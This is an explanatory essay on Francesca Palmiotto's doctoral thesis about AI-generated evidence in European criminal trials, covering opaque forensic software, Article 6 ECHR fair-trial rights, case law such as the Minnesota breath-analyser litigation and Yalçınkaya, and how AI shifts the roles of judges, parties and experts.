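# Francesca Palmiotto's doctoral thesis on AI-generated evidence in European criminal trials

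## The thesis and the kinds of evidence it concerns

AI-generated evidence is evidence that an AI system produces and that a party relies on in a criminal trial. For example, the prosecution might use a facial recognition program's match between a suspect and a face on a security video. Courts have long-standing rules for testing the testimony of human witnesses and experts, but it is less clear how those rules should work when the finding comes from a program, which nobody can question in court.

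Francesca Palmiotto, who trained as a criminal lawyer in Italy, wrote her doctoral thesis at the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence. In *Artificial intelligence and the transformation of criminal trials*, Palmiotto (2023) asks whether a criminal trial can stay fair when AI systems generate the evidence. In the abstract, she argues that such evidence transforms the trial by bringing in commercial interests, making the trial depend more on experts and moving the examination of evidence out of the courtroom. To preserve fairness, she argues, legislators need to reform the law so that the defence has access to information and experts.

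### The thesis and its public record

The thesis has five chapters, and Palmiotto describes all but the first in the abstract. In chapter II she reconstructs what fairness in a criminal trial means, both as a norm and as a matter of law, and reframes the fair trial rights in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR). Chapter III is a doctrinal analysis (a study of the legal rules themselves) of EU legislation on AI, under the themes of secrecy, transparency and reliability. Chapter IV covers the core principles of a fair trial and the changed roles of its participants. She makes her proposals in chapter V.

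Palmiotto defended the thesis on 23 January 2023. The examiners were her supervisor, Deirdre Curtin, and Giovanni Sartor, both of the EUI, Mireille Hildebrandt of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Serena Quattrocolo of the Università del Piemonte Orientale. The project seems to have grown over time, since its title was "Transparent Automated Evidence" in a fourth-year biography that the Brussels research group LSTS published for her stay there.

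The full text is under embargo in the EUI's repository until 2027, and only the abstract is public there. Readers who want more detail about the argument have to rely on Palmiotto's shorter publications, some of which are much better substitutes than others.

The text closest to the thesis is Palmiotto's book chapter "The Black Box on Trial", published in *Algorithmic Governance and Governance of Algorithms* (Ebers and Cantero Gamito, 2021). The 22-page chapter is an earlier version of thesis chapter II, according to the repository record. The most useful text for the definitions is *Regulating Algorithmic Opacity in Criminal Proceedings* (Palmiotto, 2020), a working paper from a workshop at Maastricht University. In it, Palmiotto sets out her categories of evidence, applies Article 6 to them and considers what the EU legislator could do. She had made a first version of the argument about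 one Italian phone-hacking program, Exodus, in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Challenge to the Rights of the Defense*, a 2019 post for the blog of the Robotics & AI Law Society.

*Preserving Procedural Fairness in The AI Era* (2023), which Palmiotto published on Verfassungsblog eighteen days before her defence, is the text closest in time to the thesis but the weakest guide to it. The post is mostly about automated decisions in public administration, and discusses Slovak, Dutch and Italian cases on detecting tax and welfare fraud, permits for farms and the placement of teachers. It covers criminal evidence only briefly, through American disputes over the source code of breath analysers. The post is good evidence of what she thought at the time about courts and about the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, but it offers little on how a trial should handle a facial recognition match.

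The thesis and all four shorter texts deal with the law as it stood before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. A newer account may follow. According to *Francesca Palmiotto*, her staff profile at IE University in Spain, where she is now an assistant professor, she is writing her first monograph, "Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Procedure: Rights, Rules and Principles".

### Her categories of evidence

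In the 2020 working paper, Palmiotto starts from a textbook definition of an algorithm as a sequence of computational steps that turns an input into an output. She then divides the algorithms used in criminal justice by purpose.

Decision-support algorithms inform human officials' decisions, for instance on bail, sentencing, probation or parole. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a program that American judges have used in sentencing to estimate the risk that a person will reoffend. She found that such tools were very rare in Europe in 2020. The only predictive one she could name was HART, which police in Durham, England, used to sort suspects into low, medium and high risk.

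Palmiotto's work on criminal trials is about algorithmic evidence, meaning any evidence obtained or produced through an algorithmic process. Such evidence is used to establish what happened, and a DNA match may be most of the case against a defendant. She sets aside decision-support tools such as COMPAS, whose scores estimate the risk of reoffending and are not evidence of whether the defendant committed the crime.

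In a footnote, she also sets aside cases where a party has to prove something about the algorithm itself. When the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service, it had to gather evidence of how Google's search algorithm worked. In a criminal case of this type, the prosecution would need code that the defendant usually holds, which raises a problem about the right to silence. She is concerned with the reverse situation, where the defendant needs to know about software the prosecution relies on.

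Palmiotto divides algorithmic evidence into two types, citing a 1975 article by Martha Jenkins for the distinction. Computer-derived evidence is digital data that software collects from a device or service, such as messages, photographs, documents, metadata and GPS positions. This data already exists, and the forensic software has to extract and preserve it. Computer-generated evidence is a new result that software produces from an input. For example, a program produces a DNA result from a biological sample, and a breath analyser produces an alcohol reading from a driver's breath. Facial recognition and licence plate readers also produce this type of evidence. Palmiotto compares the output of such programs, "to some extent", with expert evidence.

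With computer-derived evidence, the defence will want to know whether the software copied all the data, left it unaltered and operated lawfully. Computer-generated evidence can also be wrong because the method is bad, even when the input is sound. The boundary between the two types is sometimes blurry. A phone calculates its GPS position from satellite signals, so the position could also be called a generated result, but it counts as derived because the investigators' software merely collects it.

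### The Tea and Linda case

Palmiotto uses an invented murder case to show how much of this evidence an ordinary day can produce. Tea lives in Maastricht. On a Friday night she asks Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to wake her at nine because she is going to visit her friend Linda. In the morning Linda sends Tea her location on WhatsApp, and Tea asks Siri, the assistant on her iPhone, for the best route. She stops at a petrol station and pays with Apple Pay because her wallet is empty. At about seven in the evening she sets off home, switches on her heating through an app and asks Siri for a route without tolls. On the drive she notices a large landfill. A few days later Linda's body is found there, and the police, who have seized Linda's phone, investigate Tea for murder.

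The police would naturally begin with the phone data: the position Linda sent, the messages, and the record of the Apple Pay purchase. All of this is computer-derived evidence, as are the images from the petrol station's cameras. To prepare the data for court, an investigator runs forensic software that extracts it from the phone or acquires it from the service that holds it, and the prosecution presents the software's copy to the judge.

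For a crime this grave, a court or prosecutor might also authorise malware, software that the police secretly install on Tea's phone to tap it or access encrypted data. Palmiotto lists the malware among the types of algorithmic evidence in the case, which is slightly loose, because the malware is only the tool and the evidence is the call or message it captures. Software collected that call or message from a device, so it is computer-derived, like the contents of the seized phone. But an intercepted call can't be captured again, whereas the defence can ask for a second extraction from a phone that the police still hold.

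DNA analysis is computer-generated evidence. Technicians collect DNA at the scene, and a program analyses it to produce a figure that did not exist before, such as the probability that the DNA found on Linda matches Tea's. The prosecution then relies on that figure.

Facial recognition involves both categories. Security cameras at the landfill recorded someone, and that footage is computer-derived. The police then run it through software that compares the face with other images and suggests who it is. The suggested identity is a new result, so it is computer-generated, and it depends on the quality of both the footage and the comparison.

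The thesis covers only part of this file. In the abstract, Palmiotto limits the subject to AI systems that generate evidence, which excludes nearly all of Tea's digital trail but includes the facial recognition match. A breath analyser with a fixed formula is presumably excluded too, although its reading is computer-generated. DNA software may or may not be covered, depending on how one defines AI. She had already explained in the working paper that AI deserves separate treatment because traditional software follows a fixed, known model, while AI systems operate in environments that even their designers know only in part. One should therefore be careful when using the earlier texts to fill in the thesis. For example, a point she made in 2020 about malware carries over only if it also holds for an AI system that produces a result of its own.

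Other European scholars now use the term in much the same way. *European Approaches to AI-Generated Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (Gless, 2026) discusses evidence that AI systems produce or help people produce.

Outside the law, "AI-generated evidence" is more likely to suggest deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video or sound that pass for real recordings. Deepfakes pose a different problem. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, distinguish between evidence that everyone knows is AI-generated and evidence that someone suspects is a deepfake. Nobody disputes that a machine produced a facial recognition match submitted by the police, only whether the match is correct. But if a party submits a video of Tea at the landfill and she says it is fake, the dispute is about whether the event it shows happened.

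The two problems overlap when AI tools are used to detect deepfakes. Salvi (2024), in *Deepfake evidence*, notes that courts cannot rely on the naked eye to spot a deepfake, that human experts also have limits, and that developers have built AI tools for detection. The output of such a tool can serve as evidence. It is then AI-generated evidence in Palmiotto's sense, and the defence needs a way to test it.

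### What Article 6 guarantees

The ECHR is a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. Individuals can bring complaints under it to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. As Gless points out, the treaty has no rule specific to AI, but its fair trial rights still apply to criminal cases that involve AI.

Article 6 protects anyone who faces a "criminal charge", a term the European Court of Human Rights interprets for itself. The Court registry's *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) sets out three criteria from a 1976 judgment, *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands*: how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence, and the severity of the penalty the person risks. Either of the last two can be enough alone, so a state cannot avoid Article 6 by relabelling a crime as an administrative matter.

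For Tea, the more important question is when protection begins. It begins with a charge, which exists once the authorities officially notify someone of an allegation, or once their actions on a suspicion have substantially affected the person's situation. Tea would have Article 6 rights from the moment the police questioned her as a suspect, even if they formally called her a witness, and would keep them through trial, sentencing and any appeal. The police will probably do most of their work with software early in that period, long before a judge sees any results.

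Five guarantees are relevant here:

- Equality of arms: each side can present its case without a substantial disadvantage against the other.
- Adversarial argument: the defence can see and comment on the evidence, and as a rule the prosecution must disclose all the material evidence it holds, including what helps the accused.
- Confrontation, under Article 6(3)(d): the accused can examine and challenge the witnesses against them, a right that Palmiotto extends to the output of software.
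- The presumption of innocence, under Article 6(2): the accused is innocent until the prosecution proves guilt according to law.
- A reasoned judgment: the court explains its decision clearly enough for the accused to make use of an appeal.

The prosecution may withhold evidence to protect national security, a threatened witness or secret police methods, but only where this is strictly necessary and the procedure makes up for the resulting difficulty to the defence. The Court looks at the proceedings as a whole, so one defect does not automatically make a trial unfair.

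The European Court of Human Rights has applied these rules to computer-derived evidence. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), electronic data had played a decisive role in the applicant's conviction, and the authorities added the content of his messages on an app called ByLock to the file only after the conviction was final. The Court found a violation of Article 6, partly because he had been unable to comment on all of the decrypted material. It said national courts must give the integrity and reliability of such evidence "the most searching scrutiny" when the defence cannot test them first-hand. A facial recognition match is harder for a defendant to answer than his own messages, which he can read once he has them, because seeing the match does not tell him how the program arrived at it.

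## Why opaque software obstructs the right to challenge evidence

A defendant who cannot find out how a program reached its result will struggle to show that the result is wrong. Palmiotto turned this difficulty into a legal argument in her 2020 working paper. It has five steps:

1. Software can have flaws.
2. A flaw in the software can make the resulting evidence unlawful, invalid or inaccurate.
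3. The accused has a right to test whether the evidence against them is truthful and reliable.
4. The defence cannot carry out that test without some insight into how the software works, and opacity denies it that insight.
5. Opaque software therefore threatens the right to confrontation.

Palmiotto does not set out these steps in the thesis abstract, but the thesis itself presumably contains a later version of them. Her claims about flawed software are mostly empirical, and she cites four programs in the working paper to support them.

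### Flaws in forensic software

Non-specialists tend to expect computers to be objective and precise, and Palmiotto worries that courts generally presume their output to be reliable. She argues that the output depends on the input and the procedure, so an error in either can carry through to the evidence.

Her example of unlawful evidence is material collected by Exodus, a phone spyware program. Researchers from Security Without Borders and the news site Motherboard discovered it in March 2019 inside harmless-looking apps, which had infected the phones of hundreds of people in Italy. On Android phones, it could record calls, take photographs and copy media from WhatsApp. Palmiotto's 2019 post explains that a 2017 Italian law on police malware required investigators to get a judge's authorisation. The malware had to check that it was on the right phone and was allowed to activate only the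 microphone, and the operator had to remove it afterwards. Exodus didn't check whose phone it was on, and it had many prohibited functions. It also left phones open to other attackers, and nobody removed it. Because of these violations, evidence from Exodus would have been illegal even if it was accurate.

But it is not clear that any such evidence existed. A police document showed that eSurv, the company suspected of developing Exodus, had won a tender for an interception system. In 2019, Palmiotto wrote that nobody knew whether the police had used Exodus. A year later, she described it as malware that Italian law enforcement used for hacking, without explaining what had changed. She does not name any trial that involved Exodus.

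Forensic experts around the world use EnCase to collect data from computers, including timestamps, which record when someone created, opened or changed a file. Palmiotto cites a 2006 article by Eric Van Buskirk and Vincent Liu, who showed that a person could use an undocumented Windows system call to change all the timestamps without detection. This would matter a great deal to a defendant whose alibi depends on when someone last opened a file. But they demonstrated only what tampering could achieve, and a defence lawyer would still need some reason to think it had happened.

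STRmix, the third program, calculates how likely it is that a DNA profile belongs to one person rather than another. In 2015, a partial inspection of its source code (the instructions programmers write) revealed several errors. As Palmiotto describes them, the errors reduced the probability of a match with the defendant, so they would have helped the defence. An error in the other direction could harm a defendant, but this case is not an example of that.

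These examples show that forensic software can go wrong, but they are little evidence of how often it does, or how often the mistake would change a verdict. The fourth program is more informative because a court examined it in detail.

### The Intoxilyzer 5000EN

Police in Minnesota used a breath analyser called the Intoxilyzer 5000EN on suspected drunk drivers. Drivers demanded its source code, arguing that the machine's report was in effect a witness against them. Palmiotto reports two criticisms of the device. Christian Chessman wrote in a 2017 article that analysis of the code had revealed undetected failures, including wrong results caused by power surges and mobile phones. The other criticism concerns how the device converts breath alcohol into blood alcohol.

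The device uses a fixed ratio of 2100:1, which means that it treats blood as containing 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. The true ratio varies from person to person. We can work out the reading like this:

reading = true blood alcohol × 2100 ÷ the person's own ratio

Suppose a driver has a ratio of 1800:1 and a true level of 0.070, which is below the limit of 0.08. The reading will be 0.070 × 2100 ÷ 1800, or about 0.082, and the driver will fail the test. The error can also go the other way. A driver with a ratio of 2400:1 and a true level of 0.090 will get a reading of about 0.079 and pass.

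So a device can mislead a court even when the software works as its designers intended. But the ratio is a rather weak example of opacity, because it is a single number that an expert can dispute without reading any code, once the defence knows it. The driver lacks a measurement of their own ratio, which the code does not contain.

Palmiotto cites the final ruling in the Minnesota litigation but doesn't mention that the state "mostly won", as Denning puts it in *Breath Tests* (2013). According to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *In Re: Source Code Evidentiary Hearings* (2012), courts across the state had granted requests for the code in more than 4,200 cases, so the supreme court assigned the challenges to a single judge, who held a hearing in December 2010. The drivers' own principal expert, the company CFS, analysed the code, which filled more than 1,113 printed pages, and concluded that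 the device gave valid measurements and worked as designed.

Other defence experts disagreed. One testified that the software failed to detect interference from mobile phones, and another said that it had produced positive readings in people who had drunk no alcohol. The judge found the first expert's tests badly documented and the second expert biased, and concluded that a phone would have to be "remarkably close" to the device to affect it. He ruled that the numerical readings were reliable and that drivers could not raise the alleged code defects again in their individual trials. The supreme court upheld both rulings.

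Three justices dissented. Justice Page objected that a driver could hardly cross-examine a police officer about keeping phones away from the device if the driver could not ask why the precaution mattered. The majority replied that experts could still testify about the effects of phone interference, but not about the software's failure to detect it.

The drivers did win on one point. When someone blew very hard, one version of the software raised the volume of breath it required from 1.1 to 1.8 litres, and so reported some adequate samples as "deficient". Minnesota treats a failure to give two adequate samples as a refusal, and a driver who refuses can lose their licence for at least a year. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use these "deficient" reports without other evidence that the software had not caused them.

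The ruling therefore removes much of the support Palmiotto draws from the case. After a full hearing, the courts rejected the claim that defects in the code made the alcohol readings unreliable. They did not rule on the 2100:1 ratio, so the criticism of it is unaffected. The case is still good evidence that the defence needs access to the code. Employees of the state's forensic laboratory had corresponded with the manufacturer about the software since 2006 and were concerned that it might be rejecting valid samples. The supreme court ruled on the fault only after drivers had fought for years to see the code.

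### Can software be a witness?

Palmiotto takes the right to test evidence from *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. the United Kingdom*, a 2011 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. English courts had convicted two men after reading out statements by witnesses who did not testify, one because she had died and the other because he was afraid. The Court said the prosecution must normally produce all its evidence at a public hearing, with the accused present and able to argue against it. The accused must also be able to test whether the evidence is truthful and reliable, not just attack a witness's credibility.

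This judgment was about people, and the accused cannot question a DNA program. Palmiotto argues that the right to examine "witnesses" in Article 6(3)(d) can still apply, because the Court gives the word its own broad meaning. On her reading, it covers algorithmic evidence if the prosecution uses that evidence at trial or on appeal and it could serve "to a material degree" as the basis for a conviction. She points to *Georgios Papageorgiou v. Greece* (2003), in which the Court used Article 6(3)(d) to examine a defendant's access to original documents and computer files.

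She also borrows from the American legal scholar Andrea Roth, who argued in 2017 that machines resemble witnesses because judges and juries rely on the truth of their claims. Roth thinks the defence should be able to attack a machine's credibility at trial even after a judge has found the machine reliable, which is close to what the Minnesota dissenters wanted.

I would not put much weight on the Greek case, because a file a defendant can read is quite different from a conclusion a program has calculated.

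Even if software is not a witness, a defendant can still rely on Article 6(1), which separately guarantees equality of arms and adversarial argument whatever the source of the evidence.

### Access and understanding

Opacity can block the defence in two ways. Sometimes the defence cannot obtain the information, because a company treats its code as a trade secret, the state is protecting an investigative method, or the data is private. At other times the defence has the information but cannot understand it.

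Palmiotto draws on Frank Pasquale and Jenna Burrell. Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015) is mainly useful on access. He distinguishes real secrecy, a barrier between people and hidden content, from legal secrecy, which obliges those who know something to keep it to themselves. He adds obfuscation, the deliberate attempt to conceal something after secrecy has failed. Burrell's 2016 article covers understanding as well. She writes that opacity can come from intentional corporate or state secrecy, from technical illiteracy, or from a machine learning model that is itself hard to interpret.

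Exodus is a clear example of a lack of access. Palmiotto thinks the defence would probably not even have known which software the investigators had used or which company had made it. All the public information came from researchers and journalists. As an example of technical illiteracy, she cites Giovanni Ziccardi, who said in an interview for a 2017 European Parliament study that lawyers could not in practice challenge evidence from police hacking because they did not know enough about the technology. A good expert can help with this lack of knowledge.

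An uninterpretable model is harder to challenge, because the expert may not understand it either. Burrell argues that the interplay between code and data can be too complex to follow even when the code is clear and the data comprehensible. This limits what a defendant can learn from source code. Programmers wrote the Intoxilyzer's rule for rejecting a breath sample, so an expert could look for it in the code. But a facial recognition system learns how to compare faces from training images, so the code that runs it may reveal very little about why it matched Tea to the figure at the landfill.

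Her lawyer might do better to ask what images the developers trained the system on, how often it makes mistakes with similar footage, and whether a defence expert can test it. *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) similarly treats the data, validation and interpretation of criminal justice AI as separate challenges. Palmiotto's argument still holds despite this objection, but the defence will often need evidence of how the system performs rather than its code.

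### Transparency, explanation and procedural rules

Researchers have mostly proposed two remedies for opacity. The first is transparency, which means access to a system's inner workings. Palmiotto notes that Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing a system is not the same as understanding it, and that others warn that disclosure can help people game a system or make a company less competitive.

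The alternative is to explain, in terms a human can follow, how the system got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. Supporters of this approach hope that a company can explain a result without revealing trade secrets. In *Taking Defence Rights Seriously*, Marcia argues for explainable AI in European criminal proceedings, starting from the hypothesis that AI currently brings defendants more risks than benefits. But an explanation produced after the fact may not match what the model did, so the defence would need to test the explanation too.

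Garrett and Rudin want defendants to have a right to "glass box" AI, which people can interpret directly. They call the superior performance of black boxes a myth. If they are right, courts would give up little accuracy by insisting on interpretable systems. Making a system both interpretable and accurate seems easier for a risk score with a few inputs than for facial recognition.

Palmiotto argues that transparency and explanation can both help with the technical problem, but that neither is enough for a criminal trial. The defence also needs procedural rules for obtaining information and for getting an expert who can interpret it. Otherwise the burden of overcoming opacity falls on the defendant. The rules also have to allow for other aims, such as finishing the trial within a reasonable time.

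The Minnesota litigation supports her on this. Once the drivers had access to the code, much of the remaining dispute was about the procedural questions of what standard of proof the judge should apply and whether a driver could raise the defects again at trial.

### Yalçınkaya and the limits of the right

A prosecutor could still answer that the right to challenge evidence is not absolute. In *Al-Khawaja*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a conviction could rest on the decisive statement of an absent witness if the safeguards were strong enough. The best guide to what safeguards would be strong enough for opaque software is the Court's ByLock judgment, *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023).

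The applicant was a teacher, and Turkish courts had treated his use of the app as decisive proof that he belonged to an armed terrorist organisation. Türkiye's intelligence agency had obtained data from the app's server in Lithuania in early 2016 but did not give the raw data to prosecutors until that December. The applicant received reports based on the data, but never the raw data.

The Court acknowledged that electronic evidence is easier to alter than other evidence and harder for judges to assess. It nevertheless declined to apply Article 6(1) any more strictly, or any more leniently, than usual. It also accepted that there may have been legitimate reasons to withhold the raw data, and said that the prosecution need not always hand over a huge mass of electronic information in full. What troubled the Court was how little the Turkish courts had done to make up for it:

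- They never explained why the applicant could not have the raw data, or who had decided this.
- They did not respond to his request for an independent examination.
- They left specific objections unanswered, such as inconsistencies between different lists of ByLock users.
- They accepted that only members of the organisation used ByLock without properly addressing his point that anyone could download it from public app stores.

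The Court found a violation without finding that the evidence of his ByLock use was wrong. Phone and internet records also indicated that he had connected to the app, and the Court saw too little reason to doubt this. The ruling helps Palmiotto's argument because it means a defendant can complain that they had no fair chance to look for a flaw without first proving that one exists.

The judgment is less helpful to a defendant who wants access to the software. If the Turkish courts had given reasons, dealt properly with the request for an independent examination and answered the applicant's objections, the trial might have been fair even if they had withheld the raw data from him. The Court also repeated that Article 6 does not oblige judges to order an expert report just because one side requests it. It decided the case under Article 6(1), so it did not settle whether digital evidence can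 be a "witness" under Article 6(3)(d).

The same problem affected many other people. The European Court of Human Rights counted about 8,500 similar applications when it announced the judgment, according to its *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2023). Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025) reports that the Court has since found violations of the right to a fair trial for another 239 people.

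All of these cases concern computer-derived evidence, and the European Court of Human Rights does not seem to have ruled on AI-generated evidence yet. In November 2024, its registry described the law on AI as "still in its initial stages" in *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence*. The Court's *Article 6 Criminal* page lists 50 cases from October 2023 to November 2026, and none of the descriptions mentions AI-generated evidence, though the list is a selection and could omit a relevant case. For now, a defendant facing a facial recognition match would have to argue by analogy with ByLock and ask the trial court for an independent test, an answer to each specific objection, and reasons if it withholds information about the system.

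## How AI evidence changes the roles of judge, parties and experts

Even if the court lets Tea's lawyer test the facial recognition match, the lawyer still has to find someone who can answer questions about it, and the programmers who shaped the result probably finished their work before Linda died. The thesis's central claim is about changes of this kind, which Palmiotto's abstract calls a "threefold transformation": commercial interests enter the case, experts increasingly mediate the trial, and the examination of evidence moves out of the courtroom.

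The walk-through below is an illustration and not her own example.

### One match, from developer to verdict

A company trains a program on a large set of photographs until it can turn a face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. The company chooses the photographs, tests the program and recommends a threshold, the similarity score above which two faces count as a match. These choices largely determine how often the program will be wrong and about whom. They are made before there is a crime or a defendant, so only the company's staff, its customers and any outside testers can question them at that stage.

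The police in Maastricht buy the program. After the murder, an analyst picks a frame from the landfill footage, perhaps sharpens it, and searches a database. The program returns a ranked list of candidates, and the analyst decides that Tea is the best one. The analyst could question the result at this point, but Tea may not know she is a suspect.

Tea's lawyer can start asking about the match once it appears in the case file. Dutch defence lawyers mostly have to ask the prosecutor or a judge to order further investigation, so Tea's lawyer might ask one of them for the original frame, the full list of candidates and an independent test. At trial, the lawyer may be able to question the analyst or an expert about the quality of the footage and how Tea was picked from the list. Neither is likely to know why the program scored her above the next candidate. The judges must give reasons for the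 verdict, and they depend on the same analyst or expert.

### Commercial interests

Companies supplied forensic equipment, such as the breath analyser in the Minnesota litigation, long before AI. With AI, the company does more of the work that determines the result. A breath analyser applies a measurement that any chemist can describe, whereas an AI face comparison depends on which photographs the company used to train the system.

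Evidence from consumer products involves companies that never meant to produce it. Gless gives the example of a car that warns its driver about drowsiness. If the driver ignores the alert and causes a crash, a prosecutor may want to use the alert at trial. In the Max Planck Institute's *When Machines Become Witnesses*, Gless points out that developers design an AI system for a particular job, not to produce evidence for criminal trials. The manufacturer can tolerate many false alarms because they only irritate drivers, but a court trying a driver for causing a death can't. The manufacturer also has a stake in the outcome, because the car may have been at fault if the driver wasn't.

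However, commercial interests may not be the main obstacle for European defendants. The best evidence on this comes from CRIM_AI, a University of Luxembourg research project whose book, Ligeti's *AI Evidence and Criminal Proceedings* (2026), compares Germany, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, the UK and the US. *Unpacking AI Evidence and (Re-)Defining Procedural Safeguards in Digital Investigations*, a presentation of the project's findings, reports that courts often refuse the defence the information it needs for an independent check, but it lists trade secrets as a ground only for American courts. Dutch and British courts have held that disclosure was not necessary to decide the case fairly, and British courts have also objected to the cost.

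The Dutch cases on Hansken support the same conclusion. A state institute developed Hansken to search huge sets of seized data. After investigators used it on messages from encrypted phones, defendants questioned its reliability and even-handedness, but the courts rejected their motions. According to Gless, an Amsterdam court reasoned in 2018 that investigators needed no specific legal basis for using Hansken because they had merely viewed evidence they already had. A European court can evidently reject a defendant's motion without any company raising an objection.

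### Dependence on experts

Courts have also long relied on forensic experts. In *AI ADRIFT*, Stoykova (2026) uses the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška's image of experts who translate the silent testimony of instruments. Stoykova thinks AI creates a deeper problem because the instrument now classifies and predicts as well as measures, and even its developers may be unable to explain its logic plainly.

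Gless refines this distinction by sorting machine data into three types. Raw data are unprocessed recordings, such as a temperature. Measurement data are calculated, such as a car's speed worked out from its wheel sensors, and a court can understand them if someone discloses the algorithm. Evaluative data, which include what an AI system produces autonomously, are too complex for anyone to reconstruct fully.

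In Palmiotto's terms, a breath reading and a facial recognition match are both computer-generated evidence. The breath reading is a measurement, and an expert who knows the formula can recalculate it. The match is evaluative, so an expert can find out how often the program makes mistakes on similar footage, or run a different program on the same frame, but can't retrace how the first program reached the match.

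The dependence is even greater when someone has to decide whether a video is a deepfake. In a 2023 paper on this, as Salvi summarises it, Palmiotto asks who determines whether a detection tool is accurate. She also worries about equality of arms, since prosecutors may have access to advanced detectors that the defence lacks. She would treat a detector's output as expert scientific evidence even when a party uses it only to authenticate a video. The tool would then have to be transparent, explainable and scientifically valid.

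Few detectors may meet that standard today. Stoykova explains that traditional image forensics fails on much social media content because compression removes the features it relies on, which makes AI detection necessary. AI detectors perform well but are hard to explain and validate. They have to be trained on fakes from the specific generators they are meant to detect, so a detector with excellent test results could presumably still miss a video from a newer generator.

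Palmiotto's standard could also hurt the accused. If Tea says a video of her at the landfill is fake, a detector's result may be her best evidence, and a court that applied the standard to both sides might have to exclude that result.

Relying more on experts doesn't necessarily make trials less fair. Gless, Lederer and Weigend conclude in *AI-Based Evidence in Criminal Trials?* (2024) that American law could improve by borrowing parts of Germany's approach to expert testimony, in which the court usually appoints the expert. Tea might well be better off with a competent court expert than with competing experts hired by each side, provided her lawyer can question the court's expert properly. Doing so takes expertise, which CRIM_AI found the defence often cannot afford.

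### Examination outside the courtroom

Palmiotto describes the traditional examination of evidence with the maxim *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". She argues that AI moves this examination outside the trial and away from the parties.

This description of the traditional trial fits some countries much better than others. It fits Italy, where Palmiotto trained, because the Italian constitution requires the parties to take part in forming the evidence at a criminal trial. In many other continental systems, police and prosecutors, and sometimes an investigating judge, assemble a file before the trial, and the court can rely heavily on written reports. A Dutch lawyer might reply that much of the examination of evidence has long taken place outside the courtroom.

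AI moves the production of evidence further from the trial than traditional forensics does. When a laboratory analyst compares two fingerprints before trial, the court can summon the analyst and ask about the comparison. But nobody at the company that made the face comparison program compared Tea's face with the figure at the landfill. Its programmers decided how the program would compare faces in general, before there were any parties to hear. If a court summoned them, it could ask only about the program's design and testing.

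CRIM_AI's researchers found a more troubling version of the problem, which they call the "lead paradox". In an example from the University of Luxembourg's *The digital witness* (2025), the police use facial recognition to build a line-up, and an eyewitness then identifies the suspect. Unless the case file mentions the facial recognition, neither the judge nor the defendant will know that the police used it.

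Whether the case file mentions the use of AI depends partly on the country. According to CRIM_AI, the UK requires an indication that parts of the evidence were computer-generated or computer-assisted. Dutch reports that introduce complex forensic evidence must state whether the data are original or processed. The US does not require disclosure of the use of AI evidence.

The line-up falls strictly outside the thesis, because the program generated a lead and the evidence is the eyewitness's testimony. But it may be the best example of what worries Palmiotto. When a match is acknowledged, Tea's lawyer at least knows there is something to ask for.

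### How a judge can weigh a match

Judges in continental systems are generally free to decide how much weight each piece of evidence deserves, but they must give reasons. In her Verfassungsblog post, Palmiotto writes that AI systems neither explain how they reached a conclusion nor justify it, and that this opacity challenges the right to a reasoned decision and to effective judicial review.

Her examples there are two Italian cases about a system that assigned teachers to schools. The argument is stronger for those cases than for a criminal trial. The teachers were complaining about the system's decisions, so they naturally wanted reasons for them. In a criminal trial, a facial recognition match is only evidence, and the judge makes the decision. Judges already rely on toxicologists without retracing the chemistry. A judge could similarly give good reasons for relying on a program whose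 inner workings are unknown, if there is solid information about how well it performs and how the police used it.

A simple calculation shows why both matter. In a case described in epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, police compared a photo from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and ended up investigating an innocent person. The authority ruled that the police had broken the law. Suppose a program wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons (an invented figure). A search of a database that size will then produce, on average:

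600,000 × 1/100,000 = 6 false matches

The search will also return the real culprit, but only if the database contains their picture. So if Tea became a suspect through such a search, the match alone makes her one of about six or seven candidates. If the police already suspected her and compared only her photo, the chance of a false match would be one in 100,000. The evidence is far stronger in the second case, even though the program and its error rate are the same.

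A judge therefore needs to know the program's error rate on similar footage, the size of the database and what led the police to Tea. None of this requires explaining the program's internal steps. But if the prosecution can't provide this information, the judge has no sound basis for giving the match much weight.

In 2020, the Hague District Court said it could not check the state's description of SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, because the state had not disclosed the risk model. It held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. That was not a criminal trial, and criminal courts seem to be less demanding. CRIM_AI found a general tendency to admit AI evidence without detailed scrutiny of its validity, reliability or credibility. The difficulties it mentions are that criminal justice systems lack standardised tests for forensic evidence and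 that judging the reliability of AI evidence takes specialised fact-finding.

The same presentation also describes European courts as increasingly protective, in that they want other proof to support AI evidence and insist that human judgement remains dominant. These findings are compatible, since a court can readily admit a match and still refuse to convict on it alone. They support Palmiotto's concern that courts do not examine the evidence closely, but give less reason to think that judges let the software decide the verdict.

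### Whether presumed reliability shifts the burden of proof

Palmiotto doesn't mention the presumption of innocence in her abstract, but other legal scholars have argued that AI evidence puts it under pressure. Directive (EU) 2016/343 places the burden of proving guilt on the prosecution and gives the accused the benefit of any doubt. But the worry is that in practice, if a court presumes that a program works, the accused has to find reasons to doubt a program they may not be able to examine.

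English law has contained an explicit presumption of this kind. Counsel's *deepfakes in the courts* explains that in 1999 a common-law presumption that computers operate correctly replaced a rule requiring certification of computer evidence in criminal cases. The presumption became controversial after the Post Office scandal, in which branch managers faced prosecution over shortfalls that existed only in faulty accounting software. The software wasn't AI, so the danger of presuming too much predates AI. But a branch manager could in principle compare the accounts with the cash and receipts, whereas there are no comparable records for checking a similarity score.

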